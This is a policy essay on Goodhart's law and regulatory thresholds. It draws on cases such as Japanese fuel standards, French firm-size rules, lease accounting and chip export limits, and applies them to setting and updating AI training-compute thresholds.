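At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had found that certain measures of the money supply moved predictably with the rest of the economy, so they chose some of these measures as targets. The relationships then broke down. In his own account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but says the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen.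 He meant the remark as a throwaway joke, and recommends Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the best place to find it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist concerned with how governments evaluate social programmes, warned in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". One of his examples, retold in the encyclopaedia entry *Campbell's Law*, is a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers can raise that share by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. They can also offer a suspect a plea bargain for confessing to crimes he didn't commit. The second trick spoils the statistic and also makes the policing worse, a harm that Campbell's law mentions but Goodhart's law doesn't.

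David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses two of them further.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is only loosely correlated with the goal, so selecting by the proxy also selects for other things. A regulator that examines only the AI models trained with the most compute will include some that used so much because their developers trained them inefficiently. If compute and risk have a correlation of 0.5, models two standard deviations above average in compute will typically be only one above average in risk. This happens even when no developer games the measure, and the regulator can correct for it by expecting these models' risk to be closer to average than their compute.

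*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. England's four-hour limit in emergency departments seems to have saved lives, but a 20-minute limit might lead doctors to send patients home without examining them.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Suppose a regulator notices that the safest factories have the longest safety manuals and requires every factory to have one of at least 200 pages. The manuals will get longer, but the factories may be no safer.

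"Gaming" usually means *adversarial* Goodhart. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. *The governance misspecification problem* describes how the Soviet Union got around this with a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never legally "in orbit". The Soviets agreed to ban such missiles in 1979. Volkswagen's test-detecting software is another example of gaming. Inspections and penalties help mainly with adversarial Goodhart, while the other Goodhart mechanisms require a better proxy or less reliance on the current one.

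### Counting the cases that moved

Economists can often detect gaming by looking for bunching on the favourable side of a threshold, without having to catch anyone doing it. Researchers used this method to study English emergency departments.

Suppose a law requires yearly inspections of every boiler that holds 100 litres or more. An analyst sorts last year's sales by size.

| Size (litres) | Expected sales | Actual sales | Difference |
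|---|---|---|---|
| 80–84 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 85–89 | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 170 | 260 | +90 |
| 100–104 | 160 | 100 | −60 |
| 105–109 | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| 110–114 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 115–119 | 130 | 130 | 0 |

To work out the expected sales, she ignores the sizes near 100 litres and draws a smooth line through the rest. Sales fall by 10 from each size to the next, so the line gives 170 for boilers of 95–99 litres. Manufacturers sold 260, 90 more than expected. Sales just above the threshold are 90 lower than expected, so it looks as if manufacturers shrank 90 boilers to avoid inspection. That is 29% of the 310 boilers expected between 100 and 109 litres.

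She can also estimate how much they shrank. If every boiler is in the middle of its size range, 60 shrank from 102 litres to 97 and 30 from 107 to 97. The average reduction is (60 × 5 + 30 × 10) ÷ 90, or about 6.7 litres.

The estimate depends on the smooth line. Sales may jump at a particular size even without a law because customers like that size, so it helps to compare the figures with those from a country or period that had no threshold. Bunching also doesn't show whether manufacturers built smaller boilers or put "99 litres" on the label of a 102-litre boiler.

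### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel economy standards divide cars into weight classes and set a lower target for each heavier class. Under the standard for cars sold from 2001 to 2008, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, while a car of 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. Each manufacturer had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so adding a little weight to a car just below a boundary made the standard easier to meet.

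Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching in the weights of every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted the models in each 10 kg range, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, excluding the ranges at the boundaries, and adjusted it for the cars that had moved. At 1,520 kg, they found 3.75 times as many models as expected, and estimated that manufacturers had made the extra ones about 115 kg heavier. At 2,020 kg, they found 8.5 times as many as expected. When the government moved the boundaries in 2009, the clusters moved with them, which is strong evidence that the standard caused the bunching.

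Manufacturers made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The true increase may be larger, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one weight class.

The additional weight worked against the purpose of the standard, since heavier cars use more fuel. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee estimated that an additional 110 kg raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by about 0.02 percentage points over its lifetime. At $9.3 million per life, that comes to about $2,000 per car. Japan sells about 5 million new cars a year, so if 10% of them are heavier, the cost is about $1 billion, or roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. This calculation is rough because it uses data on models rather than sales, and so assumes that the heavier models sell as well as the others.

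A single target for all cars would remove the incentive to add weight, but meeting it would cost makers of large cars much more. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target that every car had to meet. A single target would work better if manufacturers that beat it could sell their surplus to those that fell short.

### French firms with 49 employees

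French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) uses tax data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. It finds that firms cluster at 49 employees and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

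The number of firms usually falls with size in a regular pattern called a *power law*. In France, the pattern resumes at about 59 employees, but with fewer firms of every size than the pattern among smaller firms predicts. Garicano and colleagues inferred that the duties raise larger firms' labour costs as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They estimated the total cost at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. With flexible wages, nearly all of the cost is what firms spend on complying, and only about 0.02% of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size.

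However, the tax data contain the number of employees each firm *declared*. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated these numbers from payroll records, which are harder to falsify because errors can lead to heavy fines. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% once they really had 50. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

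Tax officials had no reason to check the figure, because it didn't affect the firm's taxes. But it was often the only figure available to a union that wanted to know which firms should have a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* number passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual number passed 49.

Most of the spike therefore seems to come from false reports, not from firms that stayed small. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP may be too high because it assumes that firms above the threshold comply. Garicano and colleagues had also got similar results with payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms, not on the spike at 49.

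A later study for the French government supports parts of both accounts. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found 1,213 firms with 49 employees and only 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns, but no such gap in social-security data. They also found about 4,400 more firms than expected between 30 and 49 employees, so the threshold may discourage firms long before they reach it. This assumes the power law is a good guide to how many firms of each size there should be. They found no sign that firms were splitting into subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or hiring apprentices, who don't count towards the threshold.

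### Leases written to miss two percentages

Until 2019, American companies could keep many leases off their balance sheets, the statements of what they own and owe. Under an accounting standard from 1976, a company had to treat a lease as a purchase with borrowed money if it was in effect buying the asset. The standard replaced that vague idea with four tests, two of them numeric. Under the numeric tests, a lease counted as a purchase if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's expected life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

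Suppose an airline needs a $100 million aircraft that should last 20 years. If it signs a 15-year lease, it meets the 75% test and has to report a large debt. If it instead signs a lease for 14 years and 11 months, with payments worth $89.9 million, it narrowly misses both numeric tests and no debt appears on its balance sheet, even though it has the aircraft for only one month less.

Companies and their advisers routinely wrote contracts like this. In 2005, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that listed companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion in payments on leases that were not on their balance sheets. Much of this was for ordinary leases of shops and offices, but investors couldn't use the balance sheet to tell these from disguised purchases. David Tweedie, who chaired the international accounting board, used to complain that airlines left the aircraft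 they flew off their balance sheets.

New American and international standards took effect for listed companies in 2019. They put nearly all leases of more than 12 months on the balance sheet, so a company can no longer hide a debt by shortening a 15-year lease by a month. Compliance was expensive because companies had to find all their leases, including some buried in service contracts, and choose an interest rate to value each one. The American board repeatedly postponed the standard for private companies, which didn't have to apply it until 2022. Companies can also game the new threshold, because a lease of 12 months or less can stay off the balance sheet.

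The American standard replaced the old 75% and 90% thresholds with the phrases "major part" and "substantially all", but its guidance says that those percentages are a reasonable way to apply the phrases. The standard still distinguishes two types of lease when companies report their yearly expenses. Companies have less reason to game the percentages now, since both types appear on the balance sheet.

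### Chips designed around export limits

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for processing power and the other for how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, exchanging data at the threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified its more powerful H100 in a similar way and sold it in China as the H800.

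Slower connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, so the limit had some of its intended effect. But the modified chips were still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on processing power, both in total and relative to chip size. According to *The governance misspecification problem*, the department waived the usual 30-day delay, and the rule took effect less than a week after the announcement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned against redesigning a chip around the limit to make it usable for AI: "I'm going to control it the very next day".

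Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It scored 2,368 on the department's scale of processing power, just below a limit of 2,400, but had very fast memory, which helps a trained model answer questions. The government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but said a few months later that it would grant licences.

In January 2026, the department relaxed its policy on exporting much more powerful chips to China. It previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a separate limit. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, qualifies for this review. Exporters still need a licence and must meet other conditions, so meeting the thresholds doesn't guarantee approval.

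### Looking for bunching in AI training

A developer can lawfully keep a model's counted compute low by getting some of the model's capability from outside the counted training. A cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would therefore be worth investigating, but public data are too sparse and inaccurate to show whether one exists.

Suppose developers would normally release ten models a year trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and they cut back the training of another four to get below 10^25. An analyst would count 14 models. But if the yearly number varies randomly around ten, it will be 14 or more about one year in seven without any gaming, so the count would be weak evidence. In France, by contrast, researchers could compare more than a thousand firms at 49 employees with about five hundred at 50.

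Many developers don't disclose their compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI's benchmark method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would put a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations at about 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Even smaller errors can hide bunching below a threshold. In Garicano and colleagues' model of French firms, the threshold's effect becomes almost impossible to see once employee numbers are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

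A single model near a threshold is weak evidence of gaming. Inflection-2.5 may fall just below the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it came out in March 2024, before the Act was in force.

The European Commission can get better data than outsiders, but developers only have to notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP. To look for bunching, it would also need figures for models below the threshold, which it could request from developers of other general-purpose models. Even then, it might have too few models to find a pattern.

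Bunching may also be slight, because staying below the threshold is attractive only to developers that would otherwise land near it. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations can get below 10^26 by cutting its training compute by about 5%. One that planned to use 3 × 10^26 would have to cut two-thirds and would probably have a much weaker model.

### Making gaming less worthwhile

Lawmakers can reduce the reward for staying below a threshold by spreading duties across several thresholds. Suppose that crossing a single threshold of 10^25 operations costs a developer $6 million. A developer expecting to use 1.01 × 10^25 can save all of that by cutting its training computation by about 1%. With three thresholds that each add $2 million in costs, getting below any one of them saves only $2 million.

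Japan's experience gives this some support. In 2009, the government replaced weight classes that were mostly 250 kg wide with classes of about 110 or 120 kg, so fuel targets generally dropped by less at each boundary. The largest cluster of ordinary cars fell from 8.5 times the expected number to about four times, and estimated weight gains fell from 50–150 kg to 50–90 kg. But narrower classes would produce lower estimates anyway, because Ito and Sallee assumed that cars moved up by at most one class. The government also introduced a subsidy for efficient cars at the same time, which changed the incentives.

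Replacing a threshold with a gradual slope removes the bunching but not the incentive to game the rule. Since 2012, American rules have lowered a car's fuel-economy target smoothly as its size increases, so manufacturers gain slightly from enlarging any car. Researchers can't detect this kind of gaming by looking for bunching.

Since 2020, most of the duties that France imposes at 50 employees have applied only to firms that have reached that number for five years in a row. This protects firms that grow temporarily, but a single year below 50 restarts the count. Opponents in the lower house of parliament predicted that firms would plan several years ahead to avoid the duties, and proposed a three-year period instead. The gap at 50 employees in firms' tax returns has narrowed, but Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the narrowing began before 2020.

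Using several measures can make gaming harder or easier, depending on how the law combines them. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering whichever was easier to lower. A lease counted as a purchase if it met *any* of the tests, so companies had to stay below both percentages. An AI law that covers models above a compute threshold *or* a benchmark score is therefore harder to escape than one that requires both, but it covers more harmless models. Gaming is also harder if someone other than the regulated party collects one of the measures. In Campbell's police example, a survey of crime victims would show how many crimes the police had left out.

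An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator or court disregard an arrangement that exists mainly to get around the law. Under a narrow French version, a court can treat several related companies as one "economic and social unit" and add up their employees. This may be one reason Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that firms were splitting up. An AI law could similarly add up the training a company divides among its subsidiaries.

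Broader clauses are harder to apply. Suppose a law covered any model that its developer kept below 10^25 operations "mainly to avoid regulation". Compute is expensive, so every developer has an honest reason to use less of it, and the regulator would need evidence of what the developer intended. Developers near the threshold would also lose much of the certainty that a number is meant to provide. *The governance misspecification problem* suggests that lawmakers state a law's purpose in its text and tell courts to interpret every provision in light of it, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work.

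Inspections catch false reports but not lawful avoidance. Weighing Japan's cars, for example, would have confirmed the weights their makers reported. False reports were the main problem in France, and Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the authorities routinely check reported firm sizes against reliable data, such as payroll records.

For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors access to confidential records, including how a company allocates its compute. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's, and would protect those criteria against gaming. They would also monitor some systems continuously, because a finding can become misleading within days. Some checks should be unannounced, because a company that knows when auditors will come and what they will ask for can tidy its records first.

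Regulators can check less often when penalties are larger. Suppose a developer saves €5 million by reporting a false total. If the maximum fine is €15 million, the developer profits on average unless regulators catch at least one in three false reports. But the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more than €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so catching one false report in 60 would be enough if the Commission imposes the maximum.

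## Keeping the number up to date

American employers can obey the legal limit for a chemical in workplace air and still endanger their workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets these limits, describes many of them as outdated and inadequate, and publishes other bodies' limits beside them for employers to consider. Most of the legal limits date from 1971 and come from values that a private association of hygienists recommended in 1968. Scientists have learned a great deal about these chemicals since then, but the limits have hardly changed, which makes them one of the clearest cases of ossification.

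### Why agencies leave old numbers alone

An American agency that wants to change a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and defend the result in court. The legal scholar McGarity argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made this process so burdensome that it was no longer obviously better than deciding cases one at a time.

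In *Justice Denied* (2013), his testimony to the US Senate, McGarity explained what makes rulemaking burdensome. Presidents and Congress have required agencies to analyse how their rules affect the economy, small businesses and state governments. Courts also expect a reasoned answer to every significant comment, and can send back the whole rule if one answer is missing. Companies therefore hire consultants and lawyers to attack each detail of a proposal, and the agency has to respond to them all.

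The companies that bear the cost of a rule also fight it harder than the people it protects defend it. McGarity describes constant opposition from regulated industries and only sporadic pressure from the other side. The same imbalance can keep an existing number in place once companies have planned around it. A developer that has designed its models to stay below 10^26 operations has a reason to oppose a lower threshold, while few members of the public will know about the proposal.

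An agency that has been through all this has "every incentive to leave well enough alone", in McGarity's words. Even a legal duty to review a number may not keep it up to date. The Environmental Protection Agency must re-examine its main air quality limits every five years, but it has rarely finished on time unless somebody sued.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990, and found only weak evidence that ossification was serious or widespread. McGarity replies that such studies count mostly routine rules. He concedes that the process works for the hundreds of pesticide residue limits the government sets each year, but says it doesn't work for rules that companies will spend heavily to stop. Lowering an AI threshold would probably meet that kind of opposition, since it would determine which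 companies the law covers.

A number that is hard to change has some advantages. A company is more likely to invest in meeting a limit if it expects the limit to last, and a new government can't quietly weaken it. But the same obstacles block changes that almost everyone wants.

### Chemical limits from 1968

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it let the agency adopt existing federal and industry standards quickly, without hearings or public comment. The 1968 values became law this way in 1971. Any later change had to go through the full process, and by 1989 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for particular substances, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992).

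OSHA then tried to update hundreds of limits at once. According to its *Air Contaminants* (1993), the agency considered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212, set limits for 164 that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised one. Both industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged the rule, according to Judge Fay's opinion in the resulting case.

In July 1992 the court struck down the whole update. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains the legal reason. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1980, in a case about benzene, that OSHA must show a significant risk before it tightens a limit. The agency must also show that companies can afford to comply and have the technology. OSHA had analysed these questions for the 1989 update, but in less detail than it would for a single chemical. The 1992 ruling called for detailed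 findings that each new limit would remove a significant risk and was feasible in every industry that used the chemical.

If each of the 376 new or lower limits had affected five industries, OSHA would have needed 376 findings on risk and 1,880 on feasibility. It chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, and in March 1993 it went back to enforcing the 1971 limits.

OSHA has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances since 1970. At that pace, setting 376 limits would take more than a thousand years. In 2015, 95% of OSHA's limits had not changed since 1971, and the agency's head called them "dangerously out of date," according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). OSHA proposed a rule on silica dust in 2013, which it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year, but did not finalize it until 2016.

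Industry opposition only partly explains this. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported updating the limits in 2011, and many large companies already used stricter ones. People who agreed that the old limits were wrong still disagreed about what should replace them, and the law required OSHA to justify the new limit for each chemical separately. State governments had more freedom. Half the states ran their own workplace safety programmes in 1993, and some kept enforcing the 1989 limits.

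Drafters can avoid part of this problem by stating in the law what evidence is enough to change the threshold. A regulator might have to show, for example, that three models below the threshold match the abilities of models above it. That is much easier than proving that each newly covered model is dangerous.

### Supercomputer limits that doubled every year

Frequent updates can't fix a threshold that measures the wrong thing. The United States learned this in the 1990s, when it limited exports of fast computers to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). These limits are the closest precedent for AI compute thresholds, although AI thresholds apply to the total computation used in training, not the speed of a machine.

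The government could change the MTOPS limits fairly easily, because export rules are exempt from most of the procedures that slowed OSHA.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two values defined a "supercomputer" for export purposes, while the later ones applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. But the trend is clear, as the limit rose 436-fold in about nine and a half years, doubling roughly every 13 months.

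Ordinary products still kept exceeding the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer with pictures of tanks, because the machine was fast enough to fall under the export controls. Congress had also slowed changes to one of the limits in 1997 by requiring the president to wait 180 days before a change took effect, a period it later cut to 60 days.

The deeper problem was that buyers could link ordinary machines together. In 1994, researchers working for NASA built a cheap supercomputer from 16 standard processors, an ordinary office network and free software. Other laboratories soon copied the design. Suppose the limit is 10,000 MTOPS and a buyer links 20 computers rated at 2,000 each, for a theoretical total of 40,000. Even if the network wastes 60% of that, the cluster performs like a 16,000-MTOPS machine, although each computer is well below the limit.

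Changing the limit could not have solved this. If the government set it above the speed of ordinary computers, buyers could combine machines that were below it. To stop them, the government would have had to set the limit so low that millions of office computers needed licenses. Congress's auditors concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, and in 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

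A regulator with an outdated compute threshold for AI models should ask whether any other value would work better. If dangerous models still tend to use more compute than harmless ones, a new value can help. If the two kinds of model are thoroughly mixed at every level of compute, the regulator needs another measure.

### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. Most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. He also said that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that this threshold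 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

California's law doesn't require a transparency report for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if the law covers the company because of its other models. Anthropic can still publish such reports voluntarily.

The same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures on how well the company's models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

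This resembles the problem with computer clusters. A company may use an enormous amount of computation in total, but a rule that counts computation per model can exclude some of it. The European Commission's rule, for example, excludes experiments that only inform the company's staff.

McCandlish said "most" models, but did not name those above 10^26 operations or give a figure for any of them. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. McCandlish also did not say whether any of the models used fewer than 10^25 operations, which would put them below the European threshold as well.

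The counting method matters too. backslashN reports that McCandlish later confirmed the figure includes training after the text-prediction stage. It is less clear whether the figure also includes generating synthetic data or training larger models for distillation. Anthropic keeps its records confidential, so outsiders can't check.

Outsiders still know more than they did before the disclosure. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered his estimate after the announcement. Epoch AI's forecast of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 may also be too high if other companies have become as efficient as Anthropic.

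### How quickly a compute threshold ages

If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer needs:

compute needed = original compute × 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25.

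Newer estimates mostly show faster improvement, but they vary widely. At the high end, one puts the improvement at around 60-fold a year, a halving time of about two months, for developers catching up with an ability that another developer's model already has. Such results depend heavily on which models the researchers compare.

McCandlish's statement allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At least one Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26, so it was presumably more capable than Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction is 2.3 halvings, and Anthropic's latest release came 16 months after Grok 4, so the halving time would be about seven months at most. If the model was one that Anthropic released in April, nine months after Grok 4, the halving time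 would be four months or less.

This calculation mixes progress over time with differences between companies. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it might already have been able to match Grok 4 with less compute in July 2025. Part of the fivefold gap would then come from that advantage rather than from progress since that date, and the true halving time would be longer. A range of four to eight months seems reasonable for planning, though the halving time could be as short as two months.

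| Compute needed halves every | Needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 7 months | 9.3 × 10^24 | 23 months |
| 4 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 2 months | 2.4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A single halving time may also mislead because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A regulator that measured progress only on small models would conclude that the technique hardly mattered and leave a threshold of 10^25 too high. A small developer would also gain less from such a technique than the headline rate suggests. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore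 look for measurements from models near that threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic's efficient training means more of its models fall between the two values.

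In October an Anthropic bill with the lower threshold circulated in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he could accept some of the bill's ideas if they applied only to true frontier companies.

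Sacks is right that training a model with 10^25 operations is no longer enough to show that a company is large. If prices have kept falling at the rate Heim and Koessler reported, renting the chips for that much training now costs around $3.5 million, half the 2024 price, and many start-ups can afford that. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about three times as many models will be above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2026.

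But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, so the result also depends on how the law defines "large". Suppose a start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. A law with only a compute threshold would cover it, but one that also requires more than $500 million in revenue, as California's heavier tier does, would not, however cheap computing becomes. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a compute threshold used alone or with a low size test, but weak against one used with a test like California's. Start-ups that offer such models in Europe already face the 10^25 threshold there.

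McCandlish is concerned about capable models that fall below the threshold, while Sacks is concerned about ordinary companies that end up above it. Changing only the compute value eases one problem but worsens the other.

The purpose of a law determines whether a threshold of 10^25 operations is stricter now than 10^26 used to be. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 can do roughly what one trained with 8 × 10^25 could do two years earlier. For a law about a fixed dangerous ability, the lower number would mostly restore the old coverage. But California's law is meant to identify models "at the frontier", and an ability that was at the frontier two years ago may now be commonplace. The better argument for lowering California's number is that some current frontier models are below it.

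### Ways to change the number

Lawmakers can decide in advance who may change a threshold and what happens if nobody does.

| Mechanism | Who acts | If nobody acts | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | European Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council | The number stays | The EU has the power but has kept 10^25 |
| Annual recommendation | A state department advises and the legislature decides | The number stays | California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 |
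| Automatic index | An agency applies a formula | The number changes anyway | No compute threshold in force; a vetoed California bill would have indexed a dollar figure |
| Expiry date | Lawmakers renew or replace the rule | The number disappears | None of the five current compute thresholds appears to have one |

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold and add new benchmarks by *delegated act*, a kind of secondary law that doesn't need a new vote on the whole Act. Parliament and the Council of member states normally have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of the quick revision that AI thresholds need. It is faster than passing another AI Act, but the Commission still has to decide that a change is worth the political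 trouble. South Korea's government can also change its figure relatively quickly, because it is set in a decree that the government can amend without passing a new law.

California's legislature kept the power to change the number itself. The yearly advice it asked for should at least show the public when the number is outdated, but the legislature can ignore that advice. The Environmental Protection Agency's five-year reviews suggest that a deadline for reviewing a number does little unless somebody can enforce it.

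Automatic indexing updates a threshold without a new decision each time. American companies have to notify the government of large mergers, and from 1976 the main threshold was $15 million per transaction. Congress left it there for more than two decades, while inflation and economic growth brought relatively smaller deals under the requirement. In 2000 it raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments in line with national output, beginning in 2005. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million without another vote on the amount.

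The merger index works because government statisticians already publish a trusted figure for national output. No official body publishes one for the efficiency of AI training. Suppose a law lowers its 10^26 threshold on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, but it actually halves every four. After two years the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^25, eight times the 1.6 × 10^24 a developer would need to match the ability that originally required 10^26. An error in an automatic formula can therefore grow without anyone making a new decision.

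Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a method that relies less on forecasts. Regulators would give models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. If the first model to reach that score took 10^26 operations and a later one took 4 × 10^25, regulators could lower the threshold to the second figure. They would add a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Regulators would need developers' compute figures, so the law would have to require confidential reports on models below the threshold too.

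An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a number again, but they may let a useful rule lapse. In 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on new gun magazines that held more than ten rounds. The ban expired in September 2004 when Congress didn't renew it, without any finding that ten had been the wrong number. President Biden's executive order on AI took a milder approach. Its thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department replaced them, which it never did.

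These mechanisms can also be combined. A law could index its dollar figures to inflation, for which good statistics exist, and let a regulator change the compute threshold once a year based on stated evidence. If the regulator missed the deadline for its yearly review, a cautious default could apply, such as halving the compute threshold. Developers that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to press for the review.

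Developers also need to know which threshold applies to a training run already under way. Suppose a company starts a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in January under a threshold of 10^26, and the regulator lowers the threshold to 10^25 in March. The company would then owe reports and tests it had not planned for. The law could apply the new threshold only to runs that begin at least three months after the announcement. It would also need a final date for older runs, or companies might keep extending them to remain subject to the old threshold.

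## Checking whether the number still serves its purpose

A law can require a yearly review of its number, as California's does, and still leave a bad number in place, because reviewers may not know what to look for. *The governance misspecification problem* observes that agencies often treat such reviews as box-checking. Reviewers who start from the rule tend to ask whether companies obeyed it, which tells them little about dangers outside it. An audit for drift starts from the harm:

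1. Write down the purpose of the rule in words, without the number.
2. List recent harms and near misses of the kind the rule is meant to prevent.
3. Mark which of them fell inside the rule.
4. List the cases the rule caught that did no harm, and what it cost them.
5. Find the cause of each mismatch.

The list of harms should come from sources that don't depend on the rule, such as news reports, court cases and insurance claims. An auditor who uses only the reports that the rule requires will find only the incidents it already covers. She should also be careful with covered cases that did no harm, because the rule may have prevented it. For example, a bank may have survived a crisis because the rule made it hold more cash, so she needs to compare it with similar banks outside the rule before calling the rule over-inclusive.

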